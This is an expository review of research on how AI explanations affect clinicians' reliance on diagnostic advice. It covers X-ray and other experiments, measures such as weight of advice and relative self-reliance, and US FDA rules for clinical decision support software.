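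It may also matter whether the reader can check the reasons. The radiologists had the scan and the patient's history, so they could check each step against the evidence. The lay participants could see that a mole was lopsided but could not judge how much that mattered, which would explain why fluent text persuaded them even when dermatologists rated it poorly. However, being able to check the reasons did not make the radiologists any better at rejecting wrong advice. A chest X-ray study in the next section compares text with saliency maps in more detail.

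The model's error rate determines whether the gains outweigh the losses. In Khanna and colleagues' experiment, explanations would help on average if the model was right more than about 44% of the time. For the lay people judging moles, the threshold was 58%. The models in both experiments were well above these thresholds. The invented pneumonia model from the first section would also be above them at the first hospital, but below them at the second. With effects of this size, a well-written explanation would be harmful on average at the second hospital, and clinicians could not tell from its text that the model was less accurate there.

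## What happens when the explanation is right and the advice is wrong, or the reverse?

Clinicians tend to accept wrong advice more often when its explanation contains true observations about the patient. They tend to doubt correct advice when its explanation contains mistakes. The main evidence comes from *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), a chest X-ray study in which radiologists rated the advice and its explanation separately.

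### Four combinations

Software can give a correct explanation for wrong advice, or a wrong explanation for correct advice. Suppose an X-ray shows hazy patches in both lungs, caused by heart failure. The software suggests bleeding into the lungs and gives the patches as its reason. The patches are real, and bleeding can cause such patches, but the diagnosis is wrong. On another X-ray, the software correctly reports pneumonia in the right lung, but its explanation describes a shadow in the left lung, which is clear.

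Kayser and colleagues name each of the four combinations and illustrate it with a case from their study.

| Advice | Explanation | Name | Example | Effect on participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Correct | Convincing | The model correctly reports pneumonia | High accuracy, especially with text |
| Right | Incorrect | Confusing | The model correctly reports aspiration (inhaled food or fluid) | Less accurate than with no explanation |
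| Wrong | Correct | Misleading | The model wrongly reports bleeding into the air sacs | More inclined to accept the wrong advice |
| Wrong | Incorrect | Revealing | The model wrongly reports atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) | More accurate than with the advice alone |

A clinician who sees that the explanation for a diagnosis is poor has grounds to reject the diagnosis, which is useful if the diagnosis is wrong and harmful if it is right.

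### How the X-ray study worked

The 85 participants were doctors and medical students, mostly from Britain and Romania. They had training in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each assessed 80 X-rays, 20 with each of four displays: the advice alone, the advice with a saliency map, the advice with a written explanation, and the advice with both. The advice was a single finding, such as pneumonia, and was right for 70% of the X-rays. Participants rated the finding as not present, maybe present or definitely present.

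One neural network supplied all the advice, although the researchers told participants that each display used a different model. The saliency maps were Grad-CAM overlays computed from this network. A text generator produced the written explanations from the network's image features and predicted finding. The researchers had trained the generator on explanations from real radiology reports, so its text resembled a radiologist's writing.

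Three experienced radiologists decided by majority vote whether each finding was present. They also rated the correctness of the map, the text and the two together on a seven-point scale. When the advice was wrong, they rated how well the explanation picked out signs relevant to the suggested finding. A high rating for wrong advice therefore meant the mistake had some basis in the image. The researchers counted explanations in the upper half of the ratings as correct and those in the lower half as incorrect, so both labels are relative.

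The radiologists agreed only moderately about which findings were present, even after the researchers dropped X-rays on which one radiologist was sure of a finding and another saw no sign of it. Their kappa scores were between 0.45 and 0.50, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the "wrong" advice may therefore have been defensible.

### What the displays did

Across all the X-rays, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four displays. Differences appeared when Kayser and colleagues separated the cases by whether the advice and the explanation were correct. In the table, an explanation "matches" the advice if both are correct or both are incorrect.

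| Cases | Comparison | Difference in accuracy (points) | p-value before adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice wrong | Text against map | −6.2 | < 0.05 |
| Advice wrong | Text against both | −7.3 | < 0.05 |
| Advice right, explanation incorrect | Text against map | +6.6 | < 0.05 |
| Advice right, explanation incorrect | Text against both | +5.7 | < 0.05 |
| Explanation matches advice | Both against none | +6.3 | < 0.005 |
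| Explanation matches advice | Both against text | +7.1 | < 0.005 |
| Explanation matches advice | Both against map | +4.5 | < 0.05 |
| Explanation does not match | Map against none | −4.9 | < 0.05 |
| Explanation does not match | Both against none | −3.9 | 0.06 |

Text explanations seem to have made participants more likely to agree with the model. They agreed 67.3% of the time when the advice came with text alone, compared with an average of 63.8% for the other displays. This helped when the advice was right and the explanation was poor, because participants were less likely to be put off. It hurt when the advice was wrong, particularly if the text was comparatively correct, in which case participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with the model than when they saw no explanation. Lay people and medical students responded in much the same way to language-model text in the experiments described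 in the previous section.

As in those experiments, whether the gains outweigh the losses probably depends on how often the model is right. With a better model, text might raise average accuracy, but it would still increase the risk for each patient the model was wrong about, and the average would not show this.

In *Language as Interface to Medical Image Representation Learning*, a doctoral thesis that includes the study, Kayser (2025) writes that over-reliance on text explanations leads to more diagnostic errors. The results support this for wrong advice but not across all cases. The drops of 6.2 and 7.3 points are relative to the other two kinds of explanation, so they do not show that text did worse than advice alone. All the results on wrong advice also come from about 24 X-rays (30% of the 80), and only some of those were misleading cases.

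### What survives adjustment for multiple tests

The researchers compared many pairs of displays on several subsets of the X-rays, so some comparisons would look significant by chance. They therefore repeated the analysis with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among significant results. Some effects were no longer significant. Kayser and colleagues name only one that remained significant, the benefit of showing the map and text together when the explanation matched the advice. They report this benefit as 6.3 points over no explanation in one passage and 4.3 in another.

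The paper does not list the harm from text shown beside wrong advice among the results that remained significant after correction. Such corrections often remove results with p-values only slightly below 0.05, and the paper reports this harm only as p < 0.05. The harm is still credible because other experiments found something similar, but this study alone does not establish it.

The remaining result is hard to use in designing a tool. To show only explanations that match the advice, a developer would have to know in advance which advice was wrong, and could then correct it. Clinicians using a real tool would also see explanations that did not match. In the study, these appeared to make clinicians less accurate when they saw the map and text together. Across all the X-rays, the combined display had no significant advantage.

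If every explanation were clinically correct, right advice would be more convincing, but the explanations would mislead clinicians when the advice was wrong, because they would replace the flawed explanations that now reveal mistakes.

### The favourite display

After the experiment, participants ranked the four displays from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Text had the best average rank, 1.85, followed by the combined display at 2.05, no explanation at 2.98 and the saliency map at 3.11. Slightly more participants ranked the combined display first than ranked text first (40.0% against 38.9%), but more also ranked it third or fourth. On average, participants judged the model with saliency maps to be 17% less accurate than the model with text, although the same network gave the advice in both cases.

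Participants also rated text as the most useful display while they were working through the cases. They spent 42.8 seconds per X-ray with text, compared with 36.0 with no explanation. A hospital that chose a display by asking its staff would probably pick text, without learning how often text led them to accept mistakes.

### Wrong explanations of right advice

The X-ray study built on *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2024), in which 136 participants, both experts and non-experts, identified 12 birds from photographs. They answered first alone and then again after seeing a model's suggestion with an explanation. Each person saw three birds for each of the four combinations of right or wrong advice and correct or incorrect explanation. The explanation was either a sentence or three photographs of supposedly similar birds.

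In one case, the model correctly identified a cerulean warbler but wrongly described its head as grey. A novice who looked for a grey head might reject the right answer, while an experienced birdwatcher would probably ignore the mistake. This fits the results as summarised in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), where incorrect explanations made participants less accurate, particularly the non-experts. The paper also describes a later experiment on architectural styles, in which incorrect explanations impaired people's performance even after they had stopped using the model.

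The bird study is a less direct guide to what happens when the advice is wrong, because it defines a correct explanation differently. Morrison and colleagues counted a sentence as correct if it fitted the species the model had named, whatever bird was in the photograph. If the model mistook another bird for a Bewick's wren, a good description of a Bewick's wren counted as correct, even though anyone comparing it with the photograph might see that it didn't fit. In the X-ray study, a highly rated explanation of wrong advice pointed to signs that were present in the image, so a clinician could check the explanation against the image and find nothing wrong with it.

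### Explanations that users cannot check

Sadeghi and colleagues tested an extreme case: explanations with no fidelity. In their online experiment, 162 people judged whether a person had a high risk of stroke, whether it would rain the next day or whether water was safe to drink. Each person made eight judgements with help from a random classifier that they believed was a machine-learning system. The researchers picked cases so that the classifier was right half the time.

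Half of the explanations cited similar cases from real data. One stated that a woman had a low risk of stroke because 86.36% of people with similar values for the "most influential features" were also at low risk. The percentage came from the data, but the prediction was random, so no feature had influenced it. When fewer than 60% of similar cases supported a prediction, the software instead listed features that would supposedly have changed the prediction if they had been different. The researchers describe the information as neither erroneous nor fabricated. That is a fair description of the data but not of the system, whose predictions would not have depended on any of those features.

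A comparison group saw the predictions without explanations. The results below are odds ratios, where 1 means no difference between the groups and 2 means the odds were twice as high with explanations.

| Outcome | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Switching to the system's answer after disagreeing with it | 2.18 | 1.04 to 4.56 |
| Higher confidence in the final answer | 2.06 | 1.04 to 4.07 |
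| Higher stated trust in the system | 2.68 | 1.36 to 5.31 |
| More willing to let the system finish the work alone | 1.98 | 1.05 to 3.72 |

Explanations seemed especially likely to sway participants who had been fairly confident in their own answer. Fewer than 25% of them switched without an explanation and more than 50% switched with one, although there was no significant evidence that the effect depended on confidence.

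The random highlights in the 2019 tweet experiment sometimes looked absurd and seemed to lower trust in one of the models. The explanations in Sadeghi and colleagues' experiment looked sensible and raised trust, even though they did not reflect how the system worked. The experiment had no group with faithful explanations, so it cannot show whether misleading ones persuade people more. Sadeghi and colleagues also did not report the effects separately for right and wrong advice. The participants were not chosen for medical knowledge, and a doctor could judge some of the stroke cases better.

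### Would a faithful explanation give more warning?

Kayser and colleagues measured correctness and not fidelity, but the two may still be connected when the advice is wrong.

A model that makes a mistake has often relied on something a clinician would consider irrelevant, such as the scanner's marker in the invented hospital. A faithful explanation would cite the marker and look clinically wrong, which would warn the reader. A generator trained on radiology reports has learned which signs radiologists usually mention with each diagnosis, so it may mention those signs even if the network used the marker, and the reader would get no warning. This is an inference from how the two kinds of explanation work, and none of these experiments tested it.

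Two observations give it some support. When participants in the X-ray study rightly rejected the model's advice, they rated less correct saliency maps as more useful. Their ratings of written explanations showed no such pattern. The maps were computed from the network itself, while the text came from a generator trained to imitate reports. However, nobody tested whether either kind of explanation was faithful to the network.

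The other observation is a single case from the bird study, in which the model mistook a Tennessee warbler for an orange-crowned warbler but retrieved three photographs of Tennessee warblers as the most similar. Morrison and colleagues classed this explanation as incorrect because it did not fit the model's answer. However, anyone who recognised the birds in the photographs could have used them to identify the species correctly. The software had chosen the photographs by comparing image features and did not adjust the selection to suit the prediction.

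Even a faithful explanation can lead the reader to misjudge the advice. Wrong advice sometimes has a plausible basis. If the network really did misclassify the hazy patches of heart failure as bleeding, a faithful explanation would point to the patches and mislead the reader just as the text does. Right advice can also rest on an irrelevant cue, as most of the marker model's alarms did at the first hospital, and a faithful explanation would then raise doubts about a correct diagnosis.

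The X-ray study complicates the inference further because explanations of wrong advice generally received much lower correctness ratings than explanations of right advice. If that was true of the text as well as the maps, the generator had not removed the warning, and participants made less use of it. But part of the gap in ratings may come from the wording of the rating question, which was different when the radiologists thought the advice was wrong.

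Clinicians may also miss a plainly visible warning. In Jabbour's experiment, the highlighted bones did not significantly reduce the damage done by the biased advice.

A direct test would need explanations of known fidelity. Baer and colleagues created such explanations, though their title calls fidelity "correctness". They simulated a classifier, so they knew which part of a graph determined each decision. They gave 200 people highlights that overlapped that part by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants predicted the classifier's decisions less accurately at 70% and 55% than at 100%, while the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with fully faithful highlights, only some participants predicted well above chance. The experiment measured how well people understood the classifier and did not test whether they rejected bad advice.

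In a clinical version, researchers could train an X-ray network to depend on a known false cue. Each suggestion would come with either a faithful sentence, which named the cue when the network had used it, or a report-style sentence written to fit the diagnosis. Both explanations should be text, because comparing a map with a sentence would change the format as well as the fidelity. Radiologists would rate the clinical correctness of both without knowing which was which, and another group of clinicians would accept or reject the advice.

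If the inference is right, the faithful sentences would receive lower ratings than the report-style ones when the advice is wrong, and clinicians who read the faithful sentences would accept less wrong advice. The researchers would also need to count how much correct advice those clinicians rejected. If the ratings differed but the decisions did not, the faithful sentences would contain a warning that clinicians did not act on.

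## How is the calibration of a clinician's reliance measured?

Measuring calibrated reliance requires the clinician's first answer, the model's advice, the clinician's final answer and the correct answer for each case. Several popular measures leave out at least one of these, so their scores can improve while clinicians get worse at rejecting bad advice. Clinics seldom have all four, and most of the evidence comes from experiments.

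### Measures of influence

The simplest measures count how often people end up agreeing with the model, or change their minds after seeing its advice:

agreement rate = final answers that match the advice ÷ all cases

switch rate = answers changed after seeing the advice ÷ all cases

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on reliance. Eight reported an agreement rate and eight reported a switch rate. They point out that neither rate shows whether the reliance was appropriate, because neither depends on whether the advice was right. The agreement rate also includes cases where the person would have given the same answer without the model.

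When the answer is a number, such as a patient's risk, researchers often use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a clinician estimates a patient's risk at 30%, sees the model's estimate of 80%, and settles on 55%. The weight of advice is the clinician's 25-point shift divided by the initial 50-point gap, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the clinician ignored the advice, and 1 means the clinician adopted it in full. The formula doesn't include the patient's true risk, so the weight is 0.5 whether the model's estimate was accurate or dangerously wrong.

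Asking people how much they rely on a system cannot replace observing what they do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, stated reliance accounted for only 18% of the variation in how often participants agreed with the advice.

### Counting only the disagreements

Many of the experiments described so far counted how often people followed right advice and how often they followed wrong advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) point out in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that if a clinician and a model independently make the same mistake, this method counts the case as over-reliance even though the advice changed nothing.

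They therefore ask for a first answer before showing the advice, and leave out every case in which the two already match. From the rest they calculate a pair of rates:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers followed by right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ all right first answers followed by wrong advice

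A perfectly calibrated clinician would score 1 on both. Schemmer and colleagues doubt anyone will in practice, because some model errors follow no pattern a person could detect.

### One hundred scans

In an invented example, a clinician decides whether each of 100 scans shows a tumour. Working alone, the clinician is right on 70, and the model is right on 80. Both are right on 58 scans, only the model is right on 22, only the clinician is right on 12, and both are wrong on 8. The clinician never changes an answer that matches the model's.

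Without an explanation, the clinician adopts right advice in 11 of 22 chances. The clinician adopts wrong advice in 6 of 12 chances and rejects the other 6, so the final score is 58 + 11 + 6 = 75. With an explanation, the clinician adopts right advice in 18 of 22 chances. The clinician adopts wrong advice in 10 of 12 and rejects the other 2, so the score is 58 + 18 + 2 = 78.

A study that reported only accuracy would call the explanation a success. But the clinician's resistance to wrong advice has fallen from 50% to 17%. With or without the explanation, the clinician follows right and wrong advice at almost the same rate and so cannot tell one from the other. The explanation has only raised the rate. For anyone who follows right and wrong advice equally often when disagreeing with the model:

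final accuracy = own accuracy + rate of following × (model's accuracy − own accuracy)

Here that gives 70 + 0.82 × 10, or about 78. A clinician who followed the model in a random 82% of cases would do equally well.

By the same formula, the gain becomes a loss if the model is less accurate than the clinician. Suppose the hospital buys a new scanner and the model's accuracy drops to 60 scans in 100, while the clinician is still right on 70. Both are right on 48, only the model is right on 12, and only the clinician is right on 22. The clinician follows the advice at about the same rates as before.

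| | 80% model, no explanation | 80% model, explanation | 60% model, no explanation | 60% model, explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 83% | 94% | 83% | 94% |
| Switch rate | 17% | 28% | 17% | 28% |
| Right advice adopted (relative AI reliance) | 11 of 22 | 18 of 22 | 6 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Wrong advice resisted (relative self-reliance) | 6 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 11 of 22 | 4 of 22 |
| Final right answers | 75 | 78 | 65 | 62 |

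With the weaker model, the explanation leads to three fewer right answers instead of three more. The agreement and switch rates are the same for both models, so the hospital could not tell from either rate that anything had changed.

Real experiments have found similar trade-offs. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations containing examples had higher relative AI reliance than people who saw feature-based explanations, but their relative self-reliance was between 1.0% and 24.6% lower than that of people who saw no explanation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. This gain did not come from catching more errors, because participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7%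 with them.

Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment had a more encouraging result. They asked 200 lay people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice that was wrong for half of the 16 reviews. Highlighting the words that had influenced the model raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%. Relative self-reliance did not change significantly, going from 71.9% to 69.5%. The researchers conclude that the highlights reduced under-reliance without simply making people follow more advice. They may be right, but the margin of error also allows a fall in self-reliance of about 10 points, which is about as large as the gain in AI reliance.

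### Following too often, or in the wrong cases

The two rates show what people did with right and wrong advice, but not why they misused it. A clinician may misjudge how good the model is overall, or may judge that correctly but follow the model in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates these two problems, because they probably need different remedies. A clinician who underrates the model may only need to see its accuracy figures, while one who cannot tell when it is likely to fail needs better information about each case.

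Their method compares people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's first answer and the advice, then chooses between the two answers as well as that information allows. For the 80% model in the example, the calculation uses four scores:

1. The baseline is 80, the better result of always following the model or never following it.
2. The benchmark is at most 92, the result of picking the right answer whenever either the clinician or the model has it. This means following the model in 22 of the 34 disagreements, or 65%.
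3. The constrained benchmark is the best score possible for someone who follows the model exactly as often as the clinician did.
4. The clinician's actual score is 75 or 78.

Reliance loss, the gap between the benchmark and the constrained benchmark, measures the score lost by following the model too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss, the gap between the constrained benchmark and the actual score, measures the score lost by following the model in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the gap between the baseline and the benchmark, which is 12 here.

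| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements in which the clinician follows the model | 17 of 34 | 28 of 34 |
| Constrained benchmark | 87 | 86 |
| Actual score | 75 | 78 |
| Reliance loss | 5 ÷ 12 = 0.42 | 6 ÷ 12 = 0.50 |
| Discrimination loss | 12 ÷ 12 = 1.00 | 8 ÷ 12 = 0.67 |

The clinician follows the model slightly too rarely without the explanation and slightly too often with it. In both conditions, most of the loss comes from poor discrimination.

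The clinician's judgement has not improved, even though discrimination loss fell from 1.00 to 0.67. The loss fell because someone who follows the model in nearly every disagreement has fewer chances to choose the wrong cases. To interpret discrimination loss fairly, we therefore also need to compare the clinician with a person who follows the model equally often but at random.

The benchmark of 92 also applies only if something in each case reveals who is right. If nothing does, the ideal decision-maker would always follow the more accurate model and score 80. By that standard, a clinician who accepts wrong advice in 10 of 12 chances is relying on the model too little. Schemmer and colleagues agree that people should always follow the better performer when its errors are undetectable, although anyone who did so would score zero for relative self-reliance. A tester therefore has to know whether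 clinicians could have detected the errors before calling a low score over-reliance.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed three experiments, none of them clinical. In one, people answered questions from a law school admission test with a model's help, and explanations did not improve their results. The original researchers suspected over-reliance. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the model more often than they should have, but this hurt their performance much less than choosing the wrong questions on which to follow it. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the model was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from the participants' answers.

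Guo and colleagues argue that an explanation derived from the case and the advice gives an ideal decision-maker no new information, so it can help real people only by making the information easier to use. They suggest that explanations should show when the model tends to be right or wrong, instead of only describing how it reaches its decisions, as LIME and SHAP do.

### Advice that is always right

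Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022) show in *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking* why a greater weight of advice is not evidence of better calibration. For their clinical experiment, they recruited health workers online and analysed the answers of 28, including 20 nurses and 5 doctors. Each participant read the medical histories of two patients and estimated each patient's chance of having a heart attack in the near future. After seeing a neural network's prediction, participants gave a second estimate.

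Participants saw only the prediction for one patient, but for the other they also saw which past diagnoses had influenced the network's prediction and which missing ones would have changed it. The median weight of advice was 0 with the prediction alone and 0.31 with the explanation (p = 0.002). Participants' stated trust in the two displays did not differ significantly.

The researchers had selected only patients whose heart attacks the network had predicted correctly, so the advice was always 100% and always right. A participant who believed anything the screen displayed would have had a weight of 1, the highest possible for someone moving towards the advice, and would have looked ideal. In the 100-scan example, this is like testing the clinician on the 22 scans where only the model is right and on none of the 12 where only the clinician is right.

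Panigutti and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave the study of wrong advice to later work. They also suggest that automation bias may be present, because the explanations influenced participants who did not find them satisfactory. One doctor found that the extra information made the decision "lengthy and arduous".

Another weakness of their version of the formula is that it uses only the size of each change, not its direction. A participant who moved from 60% to 80% after advice of 100% would have a weight of 0.5, as would one who moved away from the advice, from 60% to 40%.

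### Sonographers estimating the age of a pregnancy

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, measured reliance on advice that could be better or worse than the clinician's own estimate. Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar, a doctor in specialist training, estimated gestational age, or how far a pregnancy had advanced, from ultrasound images of the fetal head. They assessed 65 images in each of three stages, at least 24 hours apart:

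1. They worked alone.
2. They saw the model's estimate, a range of about two weeks.
3. They saw the estimate and an explanation.

The explanation showed parts of earlier scans that the model had found similar to parts of the current one, and marked the regions with heat maps. The model works by making such comparisons, so the explanation came from its own calculations. The explanation showed about 80% of the model's reasoning on average, because the researchers limited it to four comparisons.

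The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days when they worked alone to 15.7 days when they saw the model's estimate (p = 0.008). With explanations it was 14.3 days, which was not a significant further improvement. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better by adopting every estimate. However, sonographers normally calculate gestational age from measurements, and these sonographers had no training in judging it by eye.

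An estimate in days is rarely exactly right, so Nicolson and colleagues needed a different definition of right advice. They compare the model's error with the clinician's first error:

- Reliance is appropriate if the clinician moves towards a model estimate that is closer to the truth than the clinician's own, or does not move towards one that is further away.
- Under-reliance is failing to move towards a better estimate.
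- Over-reliance is moving towards a worse one.

This avoids an arbitrary cut-off for how many days count as wrong. But as the researchers point out, the definition classifies reliance by the direction of the change, not the result. Suppose the true age is 30 weeks, the clinician first estimates 28, and the model estimates 33. The model's error is larger, so any move towards its estimate counts as over-reliance. Yet a clinician who moves halfway arrives at 30.5 weeks, which is closer to the truth than either estimate.

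By this definition, reliance was appropriate for 65.8% of images without explanations and 69.2% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.3). With explanations, under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance. The weight of advice was 0.65 without explanations and 0.71 with them, which was also not a significant change. The clinicians became slightly more confident in their estimates when given explanations.

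These averages hide large differences between individuals. Compared with seeing the model's estimate alone, six clinicians had smaller errors with explanations, by between 0.2 and 7.1 days. The other four did worse:

| Increase in average error with explanations | How the clinician said the explanations had influenced them |
|---|---|
| 0.4 days | Not particularly useful; proof of accuracy would be explanation enough |
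| 1.2 days | Did not make clear sense, so relied on own skill |
| 4.4 days | Lost interest in the model's view and stopped revealing its predictions |
| 4.6 days | Interesting to see how the model had reached its estimate |

The clinician who lost interest agreed with the model on 97% of images before seeing explanations and 69% afterwards. One of the clinicians who improved most, by 7.1 days, went from 49% agreement to 98%. The model was much more accurate than the clinicians, so explanations probably helped those who relied on it more after seeing them and harmed those who relied on it less. With a poor model, the same reactions could have had the opposite effects.

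Clinicians who said the explanations helped them tended to improve more (a correlation of 0.74). Nothing the researchers knew about the participants beforehand, including age and experience, predicted who would benefit.

The results of the four clinicians who did worse do not firmly establish that the explanations caused harm. Two of the increases in error were small, and no group repeated the task without explanations to show how much a clinician's error varies between sessions. The stages also came in a fixed order, so practice may have contributed to the improvements. The study shows that an average can conceal opposite reactions, but ten clinicians are too few to show how common each reaction is.

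### When the experiment resembles the job

An experiment with real experts can still give misleading results if the task differs from their work. The clearest example is a fraud detection study, *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024). It repeated a 2021 study with the same three professional analysts, who reviewed transactions from an online shop. The 2021 study had found that explanations improved the analysts' accuracy.

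The new study made the task more realistic. Fraud made up 15% of the transactions, its actual rate, instead of 50%. Analysts could refer a doubtful transaction to a senior colleague, as they could at work. The researchers also calculated the revenue lost through wrong decisions, which depended on the value of the transaction and the kind of mistake. Each display covered 500 transactions, and one display listed randomly chosen features as a placebo.

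| Display | Revenue lost | Average time | Accuracy | Fraud caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction details only | 9.5% | 79 seconds | 76.6% | 48.6% |
| Details and model's score | 8.9% | 51 seconds | 82.2% | 49.3% |
| Score and TreeSHAP explanation | 9.7% | 67 seconds | 81.9% | 38.4% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter explanation | 10.0% | 66 seconds | 80.9% | 40.5% |
| Score and LIME explanation | 11.6% | 58 seconds | 83.2% | 38.7% |
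| Score and random features | 9.0% | 56 seconds | 82.7% | 38.7% |

The model's score made analysts significantly faster and more accurate, but it did not significantly reduce the revenue lost. Most of the gain in accuracy came from blocking fewer honest customers, while missed fraud was the costlier error. Adding an explanation had no measurable benefit, and two of the three methods slowed analysts by about 15 seconds per transaction. Analysts still felt more confident with the real explanations.

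Accuracy is a particularly poor measure of reliance when one answer is much more common than the other. An analyst who approved every transaction would have been right 85% of the time, more often than the real analysts were with any of the displays, but would have caught no fraud. A clinician who called every screening scan healthy would also be highly accurate while missing every cancer. A test of reliance in screening therefore has to weigh a missed cancer more heavily than an unnecessary follow-up.

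The study had only three analysts, who saw the displays in a fixed order. Because it changed several features of the 2021 design at once, it cannot show which change removed the apparent benefit. It is also only indirect evidence about medicine, although the same simplifications are common in clinical experiments.

### What changes in a clinic

Models are usually wrong less often in practice than in experiments. The advice was wrong half the time in Schemmer and colleagues' study and a third of the time in the antidepressant study. Suppose a model is wrong on 3 of every 100 scans, and the clinician alone would have read two of those three correctly. A clinician who reads 20 scans a day would have a chance to correctly reject its advice about once every two and a half days. Frequent errors may keep participants alert, so experiments could underestimate over-reliance in a clinic where the model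 is nearly always right.

Time pressure probably also makes clinicians more likely to accept plausible advice, since accepting it is the quickest response. It may also lead them to ignore the explanation. The fraud study counted time spent on explanations as a drawback, whereas most reliance measures omit it.

Clinicians may also wait weeks to find out whether the advice was right, or never find out. People may learn to adjust their reliance when they get feedback, and the fraud analysts described this as an important difference between the experiment and their normal work. Nicolson and colleagues note that they captured only immediate reactions, while a clinician might use a tool for years. Raees and Papangelis find that researchers have rarely studied how reliance develops over time. In their review, 20 of the 22 experiments used novices.

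### What override logs can show

Researchers could study some of this with override logs, which record when clinicians reject a tool's advice. These logs cover real patients and working conditions over long periods. A sudden change in the override rate can alert a hospital to a faulty update or a department that has stopped using the tool.

But the override rate is just one minus the agreement rate. For the 100 scans in the example, the log would record 17 overrides without the explanation and 6 with it. Those numbers would be the same whether the model is right on 80 scans or 60, even though the explanation is helpful in the first case and harmful in the second.

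If the log included the correct diagnoses, the hospital could see that, with the 80% model, the clinician overrode 6 of 20 pieces of wrong advice without the explanation and 2 of 20 with it. It still could not calculate relative self-reliance, which was 6 of 12 without the explanation and 2 of 12 with it. A clinician who sees the advice immediately records no first answer, so the hospital cannot identify the 8 scans that the clinician would have misread anyway. Asking for a first answer before showing the advice would provide this information, but it takes time and may change how the clinician uses the advice.

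The correct diagnosis would also be missing for some patients. Doctors rarely order a biopsy for a patient whom both they and the software consider healthy, so errors they share may go undetected. Logged reasons for an override could help explain individual decisions, but a hurried clinician may pick whichever reason is quickest to enter.

Field evidence remains scarce. *A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics* (Barki, Chouchen and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 62 studies of clinical decision support, which found that none had evaluated explanation fidelity, clinicians' trust or usability in real-world settings. One exception is the emergency department trial mentioned earlier, in which doctors did not change their diagnoses. They may have rightly ignored poor advice, wrongly ignored good advice, or already reached the same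 diagnosis as the model.

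## What do the rules for clinical software require today?

Between them, US, EU and UK rules call for explanations, evidence of accuracy and precautions against over-reliance. None of the main ones requires developers to test whether an explanation is faithful to the model. Explanations also have an unusual role in US law, because software that lets clinicians check the basis of its advice can be excluded from regulation as a medical device.

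### How explained software escapes device review in the US

In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act took some software out of the legal definition of a medical device. Decision support qualifies if it meets all four conditions listed in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance:

1. The input condition: it does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
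2. The information condition: it displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. The recommendation condition: it supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. The independent-review condition: it is meant to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, and so not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

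Under the input condition, most of the tools in the experiments described so far are devices because they read chest X-rays, brain scans, ultrasound images or photographs of moles. Even a perfectly faithful heat map would not change that. Explanations affect the legal status only of tools that work from records and text, such as a program that suggests antidepressants or a language model that reasons about a written case.

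For those tools, the explanation can determine whether FDA examines the software before clinicians use it. Two of FDA's examples are programs that rank approved drugs by searching a database of clinical studies for the patient's diagnosis and demographics. The program for cancer drugs is not a device, because it gives the doctor the full study reports and identifies the studies that best match the patient. The program for depression treatments does neither, so it is a device. FDA does not mention how often either program ranks the drugs correctly.

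A developer can therefore take a product out of device regulation by disclosing more about the basis for its advice, without making that advice more accurate. Even a highly accurate program remains a device if the basis for its advice is hidden. However, the US health secretary can bring excluded software back under device law if it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. Software that advises patients instead of professionals does not qualify for the exclusion, however well its advice is explained.

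### What clinicians must be able to review

FDA issued the current guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January with a minor correction. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call it unusual that the agency made changes of this size without first seeking public comment. The guidance is not binding, and developers may meet the independent-review condition in other ways. FDA recommends that the software or its labelling provide:

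- the intended use, users and patients
- the inputs the software needs, how to obtain them, why they are relevant and what quality of data it requires
- a plain-language account of how the developer built and validated the algorithm, covering the general approach, the data and the results of clinical studies, so that clinicians can judge how well it would work for their own patients
- relevant facts about the individual patient, including any data that are missing, corrupted or unexpected.

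FDA's revised guidance lists "AI/ML techniques" among the approaches a developer might have to summarise, but it does not explain how an AI product could meet the four conditions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) is right about that omission but slightly overstates it by describing the guidance as silent on AI.

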